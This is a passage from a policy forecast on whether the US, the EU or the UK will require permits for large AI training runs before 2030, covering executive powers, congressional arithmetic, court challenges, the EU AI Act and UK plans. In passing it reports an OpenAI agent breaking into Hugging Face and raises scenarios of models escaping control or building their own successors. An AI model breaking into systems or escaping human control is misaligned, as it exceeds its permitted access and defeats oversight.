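Section 705 can't support a permit requirement because it lets the government ask questions but not refuse permission. Title I of the act might support one, since it authorizes the president to allocate materials and facilities and to make companies prioritize certain contracts. LawAI describes two ways to use these powers for a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its licensing requirements, or it could order developers that didn't meet them to work on something else first. An order to a single company could probably come quickly,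 while a licensing system would need new regulations. Either would be a more aggressive use of Title I than any before it. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the contract power to increase production rather than restrict it.

The act also lapses unless Congress renews it. Most of its powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress later extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump invoked the act again on October 22, 2026, to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The administration evidently still considers the act usable, but a training permit based on Title I could end if Congress failed to renew it.

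Section 708 is one part of the Defense Production Act that does not expire. It protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved. LawAI suggests that AI companies could use it to agree on a pause, or on how quickly to increase the size of training runs. Such an agreement could slow AI development without any permit requirement, and forecasters could easily overlook this possibility.

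**Export controls** are the fastest of the three. Commerce needed only a letter, and Anthropic complied the same day. The controls cover transfers of technology to foreign countries and foreign people, so they don't directly restrict an American company that trains a model at home with only American staff. But showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, and Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading of the June letter could require licenses for foreign employees who develop AI systems. A laboratory that relies on foreign researchers might then be unable to staff a large run without the government's consent.

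The legal basis for the June letter is also uncertain. Commerce treated online access to a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the license requirement less than three weeks after imposing it, so the courts may never decide whether it was legal.

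**Emergency economic powers** come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. An order can take effect immediately. It could stop a foreign company from renting American data centers for a training run, and perhaps stop foreign investors from paying for one. Biden used these powers in his 2023 order, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The powers would be much harder to use against a run by an American company with American money and chips it already owned. A later president could end the emergency and its controls as easily as Trump ended Biden's order.

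Courts would be a serious obstacle to a general permit requirement under any of these laws. Just Security expects them to quickly block a permitting system with no plausible basis in statute. Courts would give less protection against a short, targeted order. Anthropic switched off its models before any judge could rule, and a developer that received a similar letter about a training run might also stop the run before suing. A president could therefore delay a particular run by weeks or months on weak legal grounds, but probably couldn't maintain a permit system for years.

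A general regulation requiring approval before large training runs would arguably pass the four-part test, since it would bind companies as a law does. But the next presidential term begins in January 2029, so a new president could revoke the rule before this forecast's period ends.

### Precedent or substitute

Executive control could make a permit law more likely by giving the government some of what it would need to administer one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order rejects a mandatory system but still provides the basis for one, because it creates an official test of when a model has become dangerous. The events of June also gave companies a reason to want clear rules. Anthropic responded to the Commerce letter by calling for a law that sets out a "transparent, fair, clear" process for blocking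 unsafe deployments. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations.

Those calling for a new law mostly want it to cover release. Anthropic wants a process for blocking deployments, and Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, subject to court review. The government's new test can also only be run on an existing model, so it would be little help to an official deciding whether a training run may begin. A law that built on the 2026 precedent would probably authorize stop orders or require approval for release.

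Congress also might not act at all. As long as companies cooperate, the White House can influence releases without winning a vote or defending its standards in public. Just Security argues that the largest companies may be content with this too, since those with good access to the president can gain more from shaping informal decisions than from a comprehensive law. Legislators who share Conner's fear of favoritism may hesitate to give the same officials power over training.

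The events of 2026 probably make a federal law on releasing models somewhat more likely and a training permit before 2030 slightly less likely. A serious accident inside a company could change that, because a review just before release comes too late to prevent such an accident. In a milder incident, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This helped prompt calls for public incident reporting, which the White House's plan doesn't include, as Axios reported.

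## What would have to happen for Congress to enact a permit before 2030

A president can delay a training run with a letter, but a lasting permit requirement needs an act of Congress. A bill would have to get through committee, pass the House and win 60 votes in the Senate. The president would then have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto. The permit would then count as enacted even if a court later struck the law down or officials never wrote the rules, though either outcome could keep it from delaying any training.

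President Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. That leaves a successor a little over 11 months before the 2030 deadline.

### The votes

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026. In the Congress that meets in January, they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including two independents who caucus with them. They have won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races undecided as of December 5. PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) describes the House majority as the largest since 1992. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, the arithmetic is as follows:

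| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | 0 |
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto, House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

From January, Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills get hearings and votes. That removes one obstacle, but the members likely to lead on AI haven't asked for training permits. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans to require independent testing of advanced systems, clarify when companies are liable for harm, and protect consumers from the electricity costs of data centers. Zoe Lofgren of California, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, promised rules that also foster innovation. Abdul El-Sayed, the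 senator-elect from Michigan, went further during the campaign, calling for an independent agency to police AI developers. Such an agency could issue permits if Congress told it to.

Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill, the only one so far that contains a training permit. A hearing on it would be weak evidence of progress, because committees hold hearings on many bills that never advance. A committee vote to send it to the floor would be much stronger evidence.

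House Democrats could lose at least 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill without Republican support. It would be harder to persuade party leaders to give floor time to a permit bill while Lori Trahan, one of the party's leading voices on AI, is promoting a different one.

**Senate.** The new majority can confirm nominees and pass budget measures on its own, but most other legislation needs 60 votes to end debate (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). In the same article, Gregory Wawro, a political scientist at Columbia University, warned against assuming that all Democrats will vote together. Several new senators, such as Adam Hamilton of Kansas, are moderates from Republican-leaning states, and for each one who votes against a permit, one more Republican must vote for it.

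Four Republican votes look attainable for some kind of AI safety law. Hawley sponsors a testing bill, and in September, Ted Cruz of Texas and John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican leader, were negotiating a safety bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). But Hawley has shifted from proposing licensing to proposing testing since 2023, and nothing reported about the Klobuchar talks suggests the bill would require approval before training.

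Democrats have three ways around the 60-vote rule, none of them well suited to a permit. They could change the rule by simple majority, but according to Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, Chuck Schumer has refused to commit either way. He remained party leader on December 1 by defeating a challenger who wanted to end the filibuster. Democrats could also use budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending and tax measures with 51 votes. A tax on large training runs might qualify, but a permit requirement almost certainly wouldn't. Mesa also describes a bipartisan plan to let bills with support from both parties pass by simple majority, but adopting it would take 67 votes.

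Another option is to attach a permit requirement to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Congress did something similar in April 2024, when it passed a foreign aid package that included a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. But in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into their main budget bill, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House then failed to get the same ban into a defense bill, as Trahan recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). Attaching a measure to an annual bill can get it passed when floor time is short, but only if the measure already has broad support.

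### The president's signature

Before the midterms, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). AsiaOne reports that he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules.

While Trump is in office, the veto is a bigger obstacle than the filibuster. A bill with the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto also has the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and a bill that Trump was willing to sign would probably attract four Republican senators. A permit law before January 2029 therefore needs either Trump's consent or votes to override him from a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and about a sixth of those in the House. Congress overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, on the annual defense bill.

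### The case for a law in 2027

The day after the election, the AI policy journalist Shakeel Hashim predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Congress would pass a strong law on frontier AI in early 2027. He expects it to go beyond the FRONTIER Act, with tough safety standards and "mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models." Democrats have less need to compromise with such large majorities, and Republicans, whose party has just lost badly, have more reason to defy the president.

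Hashim also thinks Trump might sign, because Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers who recommended the current approach. Hashim thinks AI companies will probably soften their opposition, since they don't want to upset Congress and expect a Democratic president after 2028. Hashim concedes that nothing is certain with Trump.

Hashim's argument is plausible for a law on testing but weaker for a law requiring approval, since Trump's June order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Even if Hashim is completely right, the result probably wouldn't be a training permit, because approval of "models" most naturally means approval to release them.

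Trahan's plans are more specific. The revised FRONTIER Act would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies and require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents. If a developer failed to control a catastrophic risk, the government could order it to fix the problem or could pause the model. This would be a stop order rather than a permit, but it might apply to a model still in training, because Trahan wants the bill to cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

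Other supporters of regulation want similar measures. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Giella that a kill switch bill and an incident-reporting bill are priorities for the new Congress. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), sees support in both parties for required testing and reporting. Sanders, who is still calling for a pause, is the main exception.

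A bargain could push the law further than its supporters now expect. Many Republicans and AI companies want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and Democrats could demand stronger federal powers in return. States have made such a deal more valuable by continuing to pass laws. Illinois now requires annual independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Trahan. But a company seeking relief from audits and disclosure rules would gain little by accepting a permit requirement, because it would be a much heavier burden than any of the state laws it replaced.

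### The case against

Congress has passed very little law on social media despite public anger, hearings and support in both parties. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, compares that history with AI in *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026). Members of Congress questioned executives for about four years, starting in 2018. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, gave them tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, and antitrust subcommittees produced a 450-page report and a package of bills. The country still has no comprehensive privacy law, and the Kids Online Safety Act has been stuck since its introduction four years ago. Juries and state attorneys general did more to restrain the companies, and one settlement with Meta was worth roughly $17 billion.

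Newton blames the failure partly on the lack of a clear goal, because nobody could agree on what "safe" social media meant. This is a bigger problem for a training permit than for most AI laws. Voters who dislike AI may be worried about electricity bills, jobs, their children or human extinction, and a permit for large training runs mainly addresses extinction. Legislators can respond to many of those voters by restricting data centers, without considering limits on training.

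The only federal law Newton counts from that period is the TikTok law, which Congress passed when members of both parties saw a threat to national security. Advanced AI raises national security worries too, so Congress may be more active on AI than its social media record suggests. But competition with China, which was an argument for the TikTok law, is the main argument against a permit. Vice President JD Vance holds that excessive regulation could give China the advantage, according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

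Trahan answers that California has had a frontier AI law in force since January and is still home to many of the world's top AI companies. This is a fair defense of disclosure rules, which require some paperwork from developers, but it doesn't show that a permit would be harmless, since waiting for approval could delay a training run by months. A supporter of permits would do better to argue that the review can be quick, that the American lead is big enough to withstand a delay, or that China would accept similar limits.

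Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, gives a different reason for doubt in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (2026). Haven argues that both parties have long given in to the technology industry's money, access and warnings about the economy. The industry can now support those warnings by citing the $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the election, which Smith reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). AsiaOne attributes the losses partly to fears that Congress will slow AI and partly to doubts about whether spending on AI will pay off. Legislators who saw markets react to the prospect of regulation may hesitate to let an agency refuse training runs.

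### The companies and their money

The heads of two of the largest AI developers have called for a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI's growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down," according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. According to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), the warnings have met political intransigence in Washington.

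A company that wants everyone to slow down has a reason to support a permit, because slowing down alone means falling behind competitors. But these companies have asked for narrower laws, on blocking unsafe deployments and mandatory evaluations. Their September statements make it harder for opponents to dismiss the danger as a fantasy of people outside the industry, but they aren't endorsements of a permit.

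Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse." The worry is that large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. This objection is especially strong against permits, because a newcomer would need government approval to build a competing model. Even a high compute threshold wouldn't exempt a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

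Other companies prefer voluntary commitments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions that led to the September 29 White House accord and circulated language for it, according to reporting cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of later legislation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), which a company can meet without needing a permit to train.

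Political spending gave the industry little return in 2026. Hashim reports that Leading the Future, a pro-AI political group, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while groups backing AI safety won big. Newton says Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections and got almost nothing for it. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry as a result. That may be true for a while, but one competitive race in a Democratic landslide is poor evidence of what the same money could do in a closer year. The industry also has allies in the White House. Greg Brockman of OpenAI personally gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group aligned with Trump, in 2025. Haven expects companies to spend heavily to win back Democrats.

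### A second opening in 2029

If a Democrat wins the presidency in November 2028, the veto threat could end on January 20, 2029. Democrats would also need to keep the House and either gain four Senate seats, win over some Republicans or change the filibuster rule. Republicans will defend 18 of the 34 Senate seats up for election that year, so a gain of four is possible but far from certain. Schumer declined to answer when Fox News asked about ending the filibuster in those circumstances.

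If a new president took office in January 2029, 11 months would remain before 2030, and major regulatory laws usually take longer than that. The Affordable Care Act became law 14 months after President Obama took office in January 2009, and the Dodd-Frank financial reform took 18 months, even though Democrats held more Senate seats then than they do now. The new president would also have other priorities that needed floor time in Congress.

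Congress can move much faster with a bill it has already passed once. President George H. W. Bush twice vetoed a law guaranteeing family and medical leave, and Bill Clinton signed one 16 days after taking office in 1993. President George W. Bush twice vetoed an expansion of children's health insurance in 2007, and Barack Obama signed a version of it 15 days into his presidency. So a bill that Trump vetoes in 2027 or 2028 could become law soon after a new president takes office in 2029. But if that bill requires only testing or release approval, the version ready for the new president to sign won't include a training permit.

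The likely candidates offer limited help to supporters of permits. Stokel-Walker profiles eight potential candidates, three Republicans and five Democrats. Vance would probably continue the current resistance to regulation. Among the Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has backed the strongest restriction, the moratorium on data center construction. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, and he issued an executive order on AI in September. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) describes him and Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker as emphasizing AI safety ahead of the race.

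Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that Democrats are turning anxiety about AI into a campaign theme. Primary competition could push candidates toward stronger proposals. A specific promise to require approval before training would be significant evidence that a permit is becoming more likely. A general promise to stand up to AI companies would not, because a new president could keep it with weaker measures than a permit.

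### Accidents as a trigger

An accident could quickly change these calculations. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. The usual precedent is American drug law, which took two disasters to reach its modern form.

The medicine behind the 1938 law was a liquid form of sulfanilamide. A Tennessee company had dissolved it in a poison, diethylene glycol, and sold the mixture without testing it for toxicity. No federal law required such a test. Congress had been considering a broader drug bill since 1933, and after the deaths in 1937 it added a safety review and passed the law the following June. The law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

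The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. The story became widely known in July 1962 and revived a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver that had grown out of an investigation into drug prices. The bill became law that October and required companies to show that a drug worked and get the FDA's active approval before selling it. It also let the agency set conditions that companies had to meet before testing drugs on people.

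That last power is the closest parallel to a training permit, because it gave the government some authority during development. Congress granted that power 24 years after first requiring a safety review before sale. If AI law followed the same order, a first disaster would probably lead to rules on release, and rules on training would come only after a second disaster.

The drug cases also suggest that 11 months could be long enough after an accident. Congress took about eight months to act in 1938 and about three in 1962. Both times, a bill was already under discussion and the FDA already existed. Supporters of a permit can now start from the Sanders-Casar bill, but that bill would also have to create the department that issues the permits.

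The incidents of 2026 have been much milder, and none resembles 100 deaths that investigators could trace to one company's untested product. The OpenAI hack helped lead to the House kill switch bill. LaCasse links the Senate negotiations to worries about developers losing control of their models, and above all to the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Giella describes outages in email, air travel and banking that added to calls for oversight, though the administration insists they aren't linked. These events have led to bills and negotiations but no federal law.

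Whether an accident led to a permit would depend on the kind of accident as well as its size. If a terrorist used a model that was already on sale, the obvious remedy would be to test models before release. A permit would be a more likely response if a model escaped or was stolen before release.

People cite the drug precedents because laws followed, so these cases can't show how likely an accident is to produce a law. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous spill, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for several months, but Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. An AI accident could easily go the same way. The president could halt the model involved within a day, as happened with Anthropic's models in June, and Congress might then feel less pressure to act.

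### Constitutional objections

A developer that opposed the law would probably sue first on free speech grounds. It could argue that code and training data are forms of expression, and that requiring a permit to create something expressive is a prior restraint, which courts treat with great suspicion. Past cases give this argument some support. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that an encryption program's source code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules for it were unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

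The government would reply that a permit regulates what a model can do, whatever ideas it might express. Courts have accepted similar arguments. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that code could be speech but upheld limits on a program for breaking DVD copy protection, because those limits targeted what the program did. When a law has a purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, courts usually ask whether it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In January 2025, the Supreme Court assumed this standard applied to the TikTok law and unanimously upheld the law on national security grounds.

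A training permit may be easier to defend than release approval in this respect. Release approval can stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, while a training permit applies to a computation in a data center before there is anything to publish. But the government would have to justify the restriction with predictions about a model that doesn't exist yet, and a judge might find those speculative.

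The law's chances in court would depend heavily on how Congress wrote it. Salvador's proposed permit application includes questions about training data. If officials could reject a run because they disliked the political content of that data, courts would apply a far stricter test and probably strike down that part of the law. Clear technical criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would make the law much less vulnerable to legal challenge.

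The second objection is that a permit law would delegate too much power to an agency. Congress can't give away its lawmaking power, but it can let an agency fill in details if the law supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935, and it rejected such a challenge again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), by six votes to three. A statute with a compute threshold and a list of dangers to assess would probably survive a challenge. The Sanders-Casar bill is more vulnerable because it would let a secretary redefine "advanced" AI, though courts have upheld laws that gave agencies little more guidance than to act in the public interest.

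Opponents might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to limit the regulation of power plants. The doctrine is a serious threat to permits that a president bases on the Defense Production Act. It is much less of a threat to a statute that explicitly requires approval before training, because the statute itself would provide that authorization. Mark and Scher seem right that courts would probably uphold an approval law, provided that Congress specifies the criteria.

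### Writing the rules

After Congress passed the law, an agency would still have to decide what an application must contain, how to count compute and how long a review may take. It would normally publish a draft, take comments and then defend the final version in court. This process could easily take more than a year, so a law passed in late 2029 might have no working application process until 2031.

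A president can also decline to enforce a law. Trump postponed enforcement of the TikTok ban on the first day of his second term, and Newton observes that nobody ever enforced it. A permit law passed over Trump's veto could likewise go unenforced until January 2029.

The effect on developers in the meantime depends on the default Congress chooses. If the law prohibits unapproved large runs starting on a fixed date, a lack of rules would stop those runs, as the Sanders-Casar pause would. If the law copies the 1938 drug rule and lets a run begin unless officials object within 60 days, an understaffed or unwilling agency would delay it by only two months.

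## The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has a binding law on the largest AI models and a regulator to enforce it, whereas the US Congress has failed to pass such a law. But a developer in the EU can still start a training run of any size without the regulator's consent. The United Kingdom has no such law, although its government promised one in 2024.

### What the AI Act requires

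The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk," roughly the risk of serious, large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the day, which only a handful of companies develop. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office.

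A developer's first duty is to notify, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that companies reserve computing power in advance and can therefore know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. The developer of the 10^27 FLOP model, at a hundred times the threshold, would know when it approved the budget, so it might have to notify before the run began. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is therefore wrong about the duty to notify when it describes the EU's duties as starting once training is complete.

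The developer may argue in its notification that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter rules apply. The Commission can also classify a model that nobody has reported as posing systemic risk. But Article 52 requires only notification, not a permit, since it contains no waiting period and gives the Commission no power to refuse a training run.

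Even that duty has a gap, because Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On that reading, a developer with no plans to sell in Europe could train a model without telling the EU. It is less clear whether the act covers powerful systems that a company uses only internally. Ansari cites a legal analysis in which Pistillo finds that it does, with narrow exceptions. Neither reading would require a company to ask permission before training.

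Every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though some open-source models are exempt from part of this. Above 10^25 FLOP, Article 55 adds four duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

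The risks the EU's AI Act addresses include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Much of the paperwork required under the Act would also belong in an application for a training permit, but the Act lets a developer complete it while training continues.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the Commission's new powers. Officials can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, with access to the model itself if they need it. Under Article 93, they can order a developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models,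 block market access*, reports that fines under Article 101 can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission stop a model from being offered on the market, but it doesn't give the Commission a general power to halt training. Officials also need a reason to act against a particular model.

The EU unit that evaluates models also has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face from a company blog post. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A unit of 36 can choose a few cases like these, but a permit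 office would have to examine every large training run, and each delay would hold up a company's work.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, like the US and the UK, relies on companies' own compute figures and has no independent technical means of checking them. A regulator issuing permits would also have to rely on these figures, and a company that underestimated the compute for its training run could start without applying for a permit.

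### How long a European permit would take

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council may block. A permit requirement would take a new law, which only the Commission can propose. The Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, where the national governments vote, would then have to approve it. A qualified majority normally means 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

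The AI Act's history gives one estimate of how long this takes. The last column of the table applies the Act's intervals to a hypothetical permit law proposed on December 5, 2026.

| Step | AI Act | Permit law at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 21, 2021 | December 2026 |
| Political agreement | December 9, 2023 | July 2029 |
| Parliament's approval | March 13, 2024 | October 2029 |
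| Council's approval | May 21, 2024 | January 2030 |
| Entry into force | August 1, 2024 | March 2030 |
| Duties on model developers bind | August 2, 2025 | March 2031 |
| Commission can enforce them | August 2, 2026 | March 2032 |

At that pace, the Council would approve the permit law on January 5, 2030, five days too late to pass the four-part test. No developer would need a permit until 2031.

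A permit law could pass faster than the AI Act did, because the Act covered many uses of AI, from toys to police cameras. Negotiators added the Act's compute threshold only in the last round of talks, about six months before the Council's final vote. Legislators could likewise add a permit requirement to another bill already under discussion.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the act, shows how quickly the EU can pass legislation. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025. Negotiators had a provisional deal by late May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendments were law by the start of August, a little over eight months after the proposal. But legislators had a fixed deadline, since rules they wanted to postpone would otherwise have taken effect on August 2, and companies rarely oppose a law that gives them more time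 to comply.

The shortest realistic schedule for a permit law is probably six months to draft it, a year to negotiate it and a year for companies and officials to prepare. If the Commission started now, the law would pass in mid-2028 and apply to developers from mid-2029. With a six-month transition, which the AI Act allowed for its first bans, it would apply from around the end of 2028. An emergency could shorten every stage.

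A late start is risky because Europeans elect a new Parliament in June 2029, and a new Commission normally takes office several months later. A bill that hadn't passed by the spring of 2029 would probably miss the 2030 deadline.

### Which way Brussels is moving

The Omnibus moved the EU slightly away from prior approval. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those rules contain the act's closest equivalent to release approval. A company must show that its system meets the requirements before selling it, usually by its own assessment but sometimes through an outside body. The Omnibus added no check before training. It left the duties on the largest models in place and banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people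 without their consent.

The Commission is also reviewing the 10^25 threshold, according to its page on the duties. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26. That would exempt some developers from the stricter rules, but every run that a permit requirement is likely to cover would still be above the new threshold.

The best sign for supporters of a permit came in September, when the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier models, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported. Her support matters because only the Commission can propose EU laws, but pacing could mean many things short of a permit, including voluntary restraint. A day later, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned whether the EU could curtail AI at all. According to Uuk, Brussels has since shown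 more interest in a global agreement. Campaigners are asking EU leaders to enforce the existing act in full.

Other officials are more worried about Europe falling behind. In Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), an EU envoy says the bloc has at most a year and a half to catch up. A permit requirement would burden the European companies that need to catch up, and it would take effect only after the envoy's deadline had passed.

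### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In July, the new government repeated the idea in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws ministers plan to pass. Coulter reported in *Britain’s new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* that the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and proposed no specific law.

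No bill followed, and in January 2025 ministers published a plan that focused on AI's economic opportunities. In a Commons debate that December, published by Westminster Brief, an MP who had worked for the communications regulator Ofcom warned against repeating Britain's experience with the internet. The MP argued that the country had held back from regulation to encourage innovation and had ended up with a few large companies and too little safety.

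The latest King's Speech, on May 13, 2026, announced 37 bills but no AI bill, an absence the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called "conspicuous." The speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test new products, including AI, in real-world settings under controlled conditions. This testing scheme would not affect whether a developer may train a large model.

Andy Burnham, who has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, takes the danger more seriously in public. He gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. On October 12, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary." The measures announced that day, described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), were modest. The government would consider using its Cyber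 Security and Resilience Bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported. Narayan also asked companies not to release systems they couldn't control, a request that concerned release rather than training.

Burnham went further in describing the problem on November 30, when he said in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AI that builds its own successors without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point." This danger arises during development, which makes it one of the better arguments for a training permit. Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. He asked companies to be transparent and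 offered them help with testing, but he announced no bill on frontier AI.

### What the AI Security Institute can compel

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than a hundred technical experts and tests models from the leading companies. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, delay a release or change a training run. Its influence depends on companies' cooperation and on what ministers do with its advice.

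Cooperation has sometimes failed. Rowe reported in 2024, in *MPs on AI*, that the institute had planned to focus on testing models before release but couldn't get access to some developers' models. Access seems to have improved. In October 2026, the government said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government. But a company can still withdraw. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

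Companies may be less candid with the AI Security Institute if it gains legal powers to punish them, and its researchers have learned a great deal because companies have welcomed them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Parliament could avoid the problem by having a separate regulator issue permits and keeping the institute as the regulator's technical adviser.

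### Pressure from Parliament

Parliamentarians have tried to legislate on AI without the government. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 to create an AI authority, mainly to coordinate existing regulators. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but lapsed because of the general election before the Commons could debate it. Holmes introduced it again in 2025.

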